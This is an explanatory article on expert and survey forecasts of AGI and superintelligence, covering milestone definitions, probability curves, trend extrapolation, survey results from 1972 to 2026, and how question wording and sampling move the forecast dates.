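# Expert forecasts of machine superintelligence: why they are spread so widely and why they can shift quickly

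## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is expressed

Forecasts of machine superintelligence are estimates of when, if ever, artificial intelligence (AI) will far surpass the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some come from surveys of AI researchers, others from panels of practised forecasters or from small groups that build mathematical models of AI progress. The dates attract attention well outside the field because a government that expects such systems in two years would need to prepare differently from one that expects them in thirty.

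Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert on the institute's standing panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does nearly all desk work better than skilled professionals, in 2050. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a leading company's whole research staff will likely arrive in 2027. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports both 2047 and 2116 from a single survey, because the survey used two slightly different descriptions of machines that outperform people at everything.

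The forecast years differ partly because experts disagree. But the years also refer to different events, and each is one point on a probability distribution that covers many years.

### Milestones, from narrow to broad

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz heads his discussion of superintelligence forecasts with the question "Time Until What?" A forecast may give the time until a system has some capability, until it changes the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer alter the course of events. Most published forecasts concern capability, which varies both in the kinds of work a system can do and in how far it surpasses people at that work.

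The narrowest milestone in common use, the superhuman AI researcher, concerns one profession. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, describe it as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on its AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. Their *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it more exactly: the system must have as much "research taste" (skill at choosing research directions and at picking and interpreting experiments) as a staff made up entirely of people as good as the company's best researcher, while using 1% of the company's computing power. It must also be able to take over all the coding, using 5%. Such a system might be useless at law or nursing, but forecasters care about it because AI research produces better AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, for one, expects the broader milestones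 to follow quickly.

Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's hypothetical test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all of them at once, since there may not be enough chips to run that many copies. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers a similar range of tasks but sets a lower bar. A commercial system has to outperform the employee at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term AGI because people define it differently.

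Superintelligence covers the same range of tasks as top-expert-dominating AI but must perform them much better. The AI Futures Project defines it as exceeding the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. If the best person in a field were four standard deviations (the usual statistical unit of spread) above the median, a superintelligence would have to be twelve above it. No exam measures this, and the modellers concede that they calculate their general milestones only very roughly, by translating from skill at AI research.

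High-level machine intelligence covers a broader range of tasks, since it includes manual work. The surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and should judge whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone uses them for it. Because the definition covers every other task, a system could outthink every scientist and still miss the milestone if it couldn't do manual work such as installing the electrical wiring in a new home. The combined forecast that Grace and colleagues collected in 2023 gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do that wiring only after 17 years. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, adapted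 their definition from an earlier survey in which a machine needed only to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. They point out that the easier standard should produce earlier dates.

AI Impacts' other milestone, full automation of labour, is defined by occupations rather than tasks. It is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, full automation should already have been reached or be close. Respondents nevertheless put it about 70 years later than the task milestone, and they treat it as the broadest milestone of all.

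These definitions remove some of the conflict between the opening numbers. Someone can consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and machines that can do every job, including physical ones like plumbing, decades later. "Superintelligence" can refer to different events. Zvi Mowshowitz uses it both for AI that takes over AI research and for AI that does all digital work, and he puts the probability of even the research milestone at somewhat under 50% for 2027.

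### Where the "singularity" came from

The idea linking the narrow milestone to the broad ones is older than any of these definitions. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, which could design better ones in turn. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the name "singularity" in a 1993 essay, for a point beyond which the old ways of understanding the world no longer apply. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to a wide public and tied it to the exponential growth of computing. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used "singularity", "intelligence explosion"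 and "takeoff" in much the same sense, but differed greatly over when it would happen and how quickly.

### A forecast is a curve

Forecasters generally assign a probability to a milestone arriving by each year, rather than predicting a single exact year. They might give it a small chance of arriving by 2030 and a larger one by 2040. Plotted against the years, these probabilities form a cumulative probability curve, which can never fall because anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. The curve can be used to find the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. Years found the second way are called quantiles, and forecasters usually quote the 10%, 50% and 90% points. The 50% point is the median year. For a group, the median year is either the middle one of the members' answers or the year in which their averaged curve crosses 50%.

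For the AI Impacts surveys, Grace and colleagues build such curves from three points per respondent, each pairing a year with a probability. They fit a cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero on the day of asking and can have a long right tail, to each respondent's points and then average the curves. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve for high-level machine intelligence reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The curve for full automation of labour reaches the same probabilities in 2037 and 2116.

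The median alone doesn't show how likely an early date is. The researchers' combined forecast put the chance of reaching the milestone at 50% by 2047, but also at 10% within about four years of the survey. The same forecast could therefore be fairly described as "not for a generation" or "possibly very soon".

A curve also need not reach 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, and separately for the year, assuming this happens. The median expert gave the event an 80% chance, leaving 20% for after 2100 or never, and gave 2039, 2050 and 2065 as the 25%, 50% and 75% points for the year. The often-quoted 2050 is therefore conditional on the event happening before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the year of even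 odds to the late 2050s. The multiplication is approximate because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same people, but the unconditional date is clearly later.

The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional, since Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. Even so, their forecast conflicts with that of the institute's expert panel. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's median expert gives the institute's AGI a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives before 2100. Differing definitions don't explain the gap, because top-expert-dominating AI is in most respects the harder milestone. The panel answered half a year earlier, in April and May 2026, which may explain some of the gap.

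### Disagreement between people, uncertainty within one

Suppose half the members of one panel are sure that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 and the other half are sure of 2070, while every member of a second panel thinks the two years equally likely. Both panels have the same average curve, in which the probability that superintelligence has arrived is 50% from 2030 until 2070, when it reaches 100%. The average hides the fact that the first panel's members are confident and at least half of them are wrong, while the second panel's members are unsure but agree completely.

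In real panels, forecasts vary both because experts disagree with each other and because each expert is uncertain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in its experts' forecasts to each source. Such a split is possible because the variance of a pooled forecast equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means.

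The panel's experts disagreed, for example, about whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are a short list of famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar award. The median expert gave a 60% chance, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that one quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%.

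The AI Futures Project's modellers publish probabilities that show how uncertain a single forecaster can be. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a second posting of the project's model description. His 10% and 90% dates are nearly six decades apart, and almost all of that span comes after the median. This skew is normal, because a milestone cannot arrive before today but can be late without limit. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for forecasting very early dates, gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Both have since moved their medians earlier.

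A narrow band around an averaged curve does not mean that people agree. Grace and colleagues explain that the band around their 2023 average is narrower than the one for 2022 because more people answered, which made the estimate of the average more precise, not because respondents' views had converged.

### Exponential growth, logarithms and the S-curve

Many forecasters derive their curve from a trend. They take some measured quantity and ask when it will reach a threshold, the level that they equate with the milestone. Quantities in AI often grow exponentially, which means that they multiply by the same factor in equal stretches of time instead of adding the same amount. The doubling time is how long such a quantity takes to double. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, its size after t years is

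N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

and it reaches a threshold N* after

t = T × log₂(N*/N₀)

years. One counts the doublings that remain and multiplies by the doubling time.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a simple example, which extrapolates AI revenue until it reaches $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy. In late 2025 the leading AI companies together earned something like $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing about 4.1-fold annually, or doubling every six months. Reaching $100 trillion would take a 5,000-fold increase, which is a little over twelve doublings. At the same growth rate, that would take about six years, until the end of 2031. The modellers themselves find the calculation somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector has eventually levelled off. They still give it some weight, because AI could in principle do everything.

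The standard shape for growth that levels off is the S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and flattens out at a limit. The table compares exponential growth with an S-curve for a made-up quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months.

| Years | Exponential growth | Its logarithm (base 10) | S-curve with a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 |
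| 2 | 16 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 1.8 | 60 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.4 | 204 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 506 |

If a quantity starts at 1 and quadruples every year, it reaches a threshold of 1,024 in five years. After three years it is only at 64, about 6% of the way, and still looks nearly flat on an ordinary chart. Its base-10 logarithm, however, rises by about 0.6 every year and is already three-fifths of the way to the threshold's logarithm. This is why forecasters draw such trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios (1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100). On this scale, exponential growth is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

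At year three, the S-curve is at 60 and the exponential is at 64. Few measurements in AI are precise enough to tell those apart, yet the exponential reaches the threshold two years later and the S-curve never does. Two people with the same data can therefore answer "in two years" and "never" without either making an arithmetic mistake, because they disagree about a limit that has barely begun to affect the data.

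An intelligence explosion would bend the line the other way, because if better AI speeds up the making of better AI, each doubling may take less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project works through an extreme case where every doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months, then three, and the total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) never exceeds two years. Mathematically, the quantity becomes infinite at the two-year point, which is called a singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, and in the project's model progress eventually flattens as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. In most simulated runs, though, those limits do little to slow the climb to superintelligence.

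## What surveys of experts have found since 1972

Survey respondents can name a year without basing it on a growth rate or a model. Researchers have collected such judgements since 1972, long enough to see how the answers have changed and, in one case, to compare them with what happened.

### The first polls, 1972 to 2013

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that most of them thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. This is the one early poll whose horizon has already passed. The majority was right, since in 2022 nobody had built a machine that could do everything a person can.

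After that, the question seems to have drawn little interest for three decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count eleven more surveys, all from 2006 or later, and only four of those had appeared in academic publications when they wrote.

One of the four took place at the second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence in 2009, where Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 participants. Most expected human-level AI in the coming decades. Eighteen also answered follow-up questions by email, which let the researchers explore how participants thought such machines would affect the world as well as when they would arrive. But people at a conference on building general AI presumably believe it can be built, and the sample was small, so the survey is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole think.

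In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom collected 170 answers from a wider group. They approached the 100 most-cited authors in AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and participants at three conferences, two of them on artificial general intelligence. They used the older, easier definition of high-level machine intelligence, which requires a machine only to match a typical human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Participants at the two general-intelligence conferences gave the earliest dates and supplied over 40% of the answers, so the 2040 median is weighted towards their estimates.

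### Surveys of conference authors, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts began its series of surveys in 2016 by writing to researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey reached working researchers whether or not they had ever thought about general AI, and 352 of them answered. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, by 2061, two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's figure. They gave the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation within about 120 years.

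Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, got similar dates in a survey published in 2018. He mainly studied which occupations were at risk of automation, but he also asked three groups one question about high-level machine intelligence. The median was 2065 for 200 authors from two AI conferences and 2061 for 101 robotics specialists. The third group was 548 non-specialists who had been reading an online article about Libratus, an AI system that beat professional poker players. Their median was 2039, more than twenty years earlier than that of either specialist group.

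Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran their own survey in summer 2018. They approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences: ICML and IJCAI (a general AI conference), held one after the other in Stockholm, and a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses. The questionnaire did not use terms such as "artificial general intelligence". Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are currently paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human.

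The median answers were 10 years for half of all paid tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%, which correspond to 2028, 2043 and 2068. Matching a typical human at 99% of tasks should be easier than beating human workers on both quality and cost at every task, yet its median date is seven years later than the AI Impacts median for the harder milestone. Different people answered the two surveys, two years apart, but the later date for the easier milestone still suggests that the dates are accurate to within a decade at best.

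AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the combined forecast had fallen from 45 years to 37 since the previous survey. Because the surveys were six years apart, the median year moved only from 2061 to 2059. The number of respondents roughly doubled to 738, and each saw a random selection of the questions to keep the questionnaire short.

In 2023 the date moved twelve years earlier, to 2047. AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues that year instead of two, and received 2,778 answers. Some of the change may therefore come from asking different kinds of researchers.

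The fourth survey again drew on six venues, and the forecast date still moved, so it is harder to attribute the whole shift to the sample. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not release them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives 2042 as the median year for high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023. About 10% (2,052) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

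The 2042 figure is probably later than AI researchers would estimate now, for two reasons. It was already 21 months old when it appeared. The survey's authors also think it underrepresents researchers at the frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its addresses. These researchers tend to expect faster progress than academics do.

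Here are the medians for the surveys up to 2024. Where a survey had several groups or milestones, the table shows the one closest to high-level machine intelligence.

| Asked | Survey | Answers | Milestone | Median year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | – | Roughly human-level machine intelligence | 2022 or later | 50 or more |
| 2009 | Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel | 21 | Human-level AI | "coming decades" | – |
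| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Most professions, at a typical human's level | 2040 | about 28 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 45 |
| Published 2018 | Walsh (AI authors only) | 200 | High-level machine intelligence | 2065 | about 47 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 164 | 99% of paid tasks, at a typical human's level | 2068 | 50 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | High-level machine intelligence | 2059 | 37 |
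| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts | 1,580 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | 18 |

The AI Impacts dates for full automation of labour have moved more erratically. The 2016 forecast of 120 years corresponds to about 2136. By 2022 the date had moved back to 2164, although the date for high-level machine intelligence had become slightly earlier. The full-automation date then fell to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The gap between the two milestones, which is partly due to how AI Impacts words its questions, has narrowed from 69 years to 56 since 2023. Portfolio notes that the researchers who ran the survey find the size of the gap hard to explain.

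### Two polls from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel instead of drawing a new sample each time. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also asks the same questions of superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments but may not know much about AI.

In the spring of 2026 the superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'. Both groups gave a median 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Both dates are later than the AI Impacts respondents' 2042, which was given 16 months earlier for a milestone that includes physical work. Different definitions may partly explain the gap, because the institute requires a commercial product that a majority of a large panel recognises as AGI,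 while AI Impacts asks only about feasibility. But the institute's respondents may simply be more conservative, and if so, their answers are evidence against the idea that everyone's dates are converging on the near future.

The same panellists also rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts on average gave level 10 a probability of 11%, and the superforecasters 8.5%. Both groups thought level 8 the most likely. Since they put the chance of AGI by the end of the 2030s at about one in five, many of them evidently imagine AGI arriving without transforming human life at level 10 by 2040.

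A smaller poll found much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, 22% of them thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. So about two-thirds thought AGI was already here or expected it within five years, while the institute's median expert that same year chose 2050.

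The definitions explain some of this. Cybernews counted any system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. That definition is far easier to satisfy than the institute's. Respondents also needed only to have contributed to a preprint on AI or machine learning. There were 103 of them, so each percentage point is about one person.

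Cybernews also asked about superintelligence itself, defining it in roughly the usual way. About 6% of respondents thought it already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it could take more than 25 years. The 6% figure is hard to take at face value, but it is a reminder that a few respondents in any survey will read the question very differently from how it was meant.

### The shape of the answers

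These answers are lopsided, which a median alone does not show. The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues reports both medians and means for each milestone. For a single system able to do 99% of paid tasks, the median estimate of the time until a 50% chance was 50 years, and the mean was 106. A mean about twice the median indicates that a minority of respondents gave answers in centuries, which raised the mean.

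Extreme answers can even make the averages illogical. Respondents estimated when many specialised AI systems would between them be able to do 90% of paid tasks, and when one broadly capable system could do so alone. The single system would also meet the first description, so the first milestone cannot come later than the second. The medians fit this order, at 25 years for the collection and 32.5 for the single system, but a few extreme answers reversed it in the means, which were 65 and 61 years. This is a good reason to distrust any survey that reports a mean year.

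Some people think the milestone will never arrive. Müller and Bostrom offered "never" as an answer and otherwise accepted forecasts of up to 5,000 years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not offer this option but treated any number above 5,000 years as "never", and some respondents confirmed in the comments that they meant this. Of the 164 people who completed the questionnaire, 15 gave such an answer for the 99% milestones. Fewer did so for easier milestones: eight for a single system doing 90% of tasks, six for a collection of systems doing 90%, and five for half of all tasks. In the Cybernews poll, 4% thought that nobody can build AGI.

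How researchers treat these answers affects the median. Gruetzemacher and colleagues seem to have dropped them before fitting their curves, since no curve can be fitted to "never". If they had kept all 164 people and ranked the 15 "never" answers last, the median would have moved to about the 55th percentile of those who named a date. The change is modest because so few people answered "never". If many more had, the median of those who named a date would be much too early for the whole group, just as the institute's conditional 2050 is too early as an unconditional date.

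Individual forecasts also have this tail. Respondents in 2018 gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone. For one system doing 99% of tasks, the median answers were 30, 50 and 100 years, so the typical respondent's plausible range ran from about 2048 to 2118, with twenty years before the middle date and fifty after it. Respondents expected a system to do half of all tasks sooner, with median answers of 5, 10 and 28.5 years, but they were still far from sure about the date. That range is much shorter but proportionally wider, since the late date is almost six times as far away as the early one, compared with just over three times for 99% of tasks.

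Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than those at ICML and IJCAI, the other two conferences they visited. Which conference people attended had a statistically significant effect on the forecasts for every milestone. A pooled curve can therefore include a group that is more optimistic and more confident than everyone else. AI Impacts also found wide disagreement between individuals in 2023. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed those answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and points out that the fitting and averaging used to produce the published curve both involve judgement.

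### After human level

Most survey dates are for human-level AI or something slightly above it. A date for superintelligence also requires an estimate of how long the next step would take, and far fewer surveys have collected one.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected AI to move from high-level machine intelligence to superintelligence in less than 30 years. Adding this to their median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence would put superintelligence before 2070, though adding medians gives only a rough estimate.

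AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2022, along with one about an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to *2022 AI Expert Survey Results*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median respondent thought the argument had an "about even chance" of being broadly correct, and gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years after high-level machine intelligence.

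Suppose one researcher held both median views from that survey, with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059 and a 60% chance of vastly better machines within 30 years of it. The chance that both happen within those periods, and so by 2089, is 50% × 60%, or 30%. The total chance of vastly better machines by 2089 is slightly higher, because the first milestone could arrive after 2059 and the second could follow quickly. This researcher could reasonably doubt that superintelligence will arrive this century while thinking an intelligence explosion is as likely as not. If the first date is 2042, as in the latest survey, and the second answer has not changed, the same 30% applies to 2072.

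However, a 30-year window is too long to be of much use in studying an intelligence explosion. The answer "within 30 years" would be correct whether machines took six months to go from matching people to far surpassing them, or 29 years of ordinary engineering. The answers show that most researchers don't expect progress to stop at the human level, but not whether they expect it to speed up.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They largely agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics, and then at AI development, until it worked as an autonomous developer rather than an assistant. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and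 those at the frontier companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. But 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least some of those who doubted explosive growth took the possibility seriously enough to worry about it. The interviewers chose leading researchers and spoke to only 25, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of the whole field holds either view.

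In the Cybernews poll a year later, 26% of respondents said that recursive self-improvement, where an AI system helps build a better version of itself that can then continue with little human help, was already possible. Another 21% expected it within two years, 35% said three to 25 years and 3% said never. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, 70% thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough. These answers suggest that many respondents expect AI to improve AI but don't expect an intelligence explosion to follow.

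### "Always twenty years away"

An old joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. If that were true, the median forecast in every survey would be twenty years after the survey was taken.

In surveys from 1972 to 2018, the date mainstream researchers predicted kept receding, as in the joke, but it stayed closer to fifty years away than twenty. In 1972, most of Michie's respondents said 50 years or more. The AI Impacts figure was 45 years in 2016, and two years later Gruetzemacher and colleagues got 50 years for nearly all paid tasks.

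Predictions of around twenty years came mostly from other groups. The median date given by Walsh's poker readers was about 21 years away, while the specialists in his survey gave a median more than 40 years away. In Müller and Bostrom's sample, which had a large share of people from general-AI conferences, the median was about 28 years away. The joke about twenty years may well have come from listening to people who volunteer predictions, since someone who expects nothing for fifty years has little reason to announce it.

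The AI Impacts surveys have broken the pattern since 2016. The median forecast in the first survey was 2061, 45 years away. In the fourth, eight years later, it was 2042, 18 years away. The distance shrank by 27 years, eight because time had passed and 19 because the median forecast moved earlier. If the distance had stayed constant, as in the joke, the median would have risen by eight years, to 2069.

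A sceptic could reply that the joke has only now come true. The median date for even odds in the AI Impacts surveys was 24 years away in 2023 and 18 in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put it 24 years away again in 2026, even before allowing for the 20% chance that they are wrong about this century. But the 2026 estimate comes from different people answering a different question, so it doesn't continue the AI Impacts series. Repeating the AI Impacts question with a similar sample would be a better test. If the median in December 2026 were still 18 years away, it would have moved from 2042 to 2044, and the joke would hold. If it were 2042 or earlier, the joke would still be wrong.

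## How wording, sampling and averaging change the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to the questions, so the two groups whose answers produced the 2047 and 2116 dates should have held much the same views. Nearly all of the 69-year gap must therefore come from differences between the questions. Survey organizers' other choices also change the date, though mostly by less.

### Tasks and occupations

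In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. The two forecast dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks, including deciding what to do next and coordinating with colleagues.

The 2016 answers contain an even plainer contradiction. Anyone who expects machines to do every task better than people by a certain date should expect them to do AI research by then too. But according to Grace and colleagues, respondents who had studied in Asia gave machines even odds of doing every task within 30 years, while their median for the job of AI researcher alone was 109 years. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and about 124 years.

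Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, which exceeded 60 years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. If both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when the same question is worded differently. But only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering the occupation question might therefore have allowed for wars or economic collapse, although they would have to be very pessimistic about this century for that to add 69 years.

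The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents in the occupation group forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and give a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. The task group wasn't asked to do this, so its respondents may have pictured typical tasks instead of the hardest ones. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the task group similar preliminary questions.

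The survey also provided an indirect estimate of the date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for tasks and far from the 93 for occupations. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because each projection covers one research area and machines cannot do every task until the slowest area is finished. However, the projections assume a constant rate, and most respondents thought progress in their area had sped up.

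Readers mostly encounter the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of its timing questions. A randomly chosen half of the respondents estimated the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being reached. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For occupations the last period was 50 years. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it for consistency.) Each person saw the same form throughout.

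A forecaster with a settled probability curve would use the same curve to answer either version of the question. Adamczewski reports these median answers from 2023, taken before any curve fitting.

| Milestone | Respondents supplied the years | Respondents supplied the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
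| Machines can do every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For tasks, a 50% chance is 20 years away in one form of the question and 40 in the other. After fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues get 17 and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057. The published 2047 is a compromise between the two. For occupations, only the 10% chance can be compared directly, and it is 40 years away in one form and 50 in the other. The table shows that the gap between tasks and occupations was already in the raw answers, so the later processing did not create it.

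The same effect appeared in every forecasting question of the 2016 survey and in its pilot studies. Psychologists had documented it before, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form of question gives more accurate forecasts, so they gave both equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable when nobody knows which form to trust, but if one is badly biased, half the bias remains in the average.

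Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found the effect again in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which used a survey from late 2019. They analyzed 289 forecasts from authors at the two leading machine-learning conferences to see what predicted how far away a respondent put even odds. When they considered only personal characteristics, respondents who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. Once they added features of the survey itself, only the form of the question was a statistically significant predictor. Respondents who supplied years gave timelines 57% shorter, which would turn 40 years into about 17.

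The form of a question can have a significant effect on forecasts without explaining most of the disagreement. In the 2023 survey, people who answered the same question in the same form still differed widely. Among respondents who supplied years for the task milestone, the middle 70% put even odds anywhere from 7 to 50 years away. For occupations, the range was 20 to 200 years.

A much larger effect has appeared in estimates of small probabilities. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, discusses an experiment on estimates of the risk of human extinction. People who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. Grace notes that she knows of only one observation of this effect, and that the participants were members of the public. Still, superintelligence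 forecasts for the next few years also involve small probabilities, and a respondent who enters 1% may not have distinguished it from 0.01%.

### Who answers

Survey results can also be biased if the people who reply differ from those who don't. The response rate of the AI Impacts surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, which leaves more room for this bias. Low rates are common for surveys this large. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited.

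AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts offered everyone $50 after a pilot in which people offered the reward replied at a substantially higher rate than those who weren't. The invitation also linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers, so a curious recipient could have guessed more. But only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given a great deal of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, which makes it unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the sample.

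The organisers also looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people from Asia at 84%. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with the date a person gave, but region did. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents.

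Grace concludes that a perfectly representative survey would have produced an earlier date, but the correction is probably small. People who had studied in Asia made up about 39% of those who answered the task question and gave a known region. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, they would have made up about 46% of a representative sample. Shifting seven percentage points of the sample to a group whose date is 11 years earlier moves the combined date by less than a year.

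In 2016 the regional difference was much larger. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 30 years for respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 for those who had studied in North America. It was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents. Neither seniority nor citations predicted a respondent's date, so the gap doesn't look like a difference in expertise. Grace and colleagues used place of undergraduate study as a proxy for country of origin, and many of the Asian-educated respondents were working elsewhere by then. A survey that had reached only Americans in 2016 would have produced a date about three decades later than the published one.

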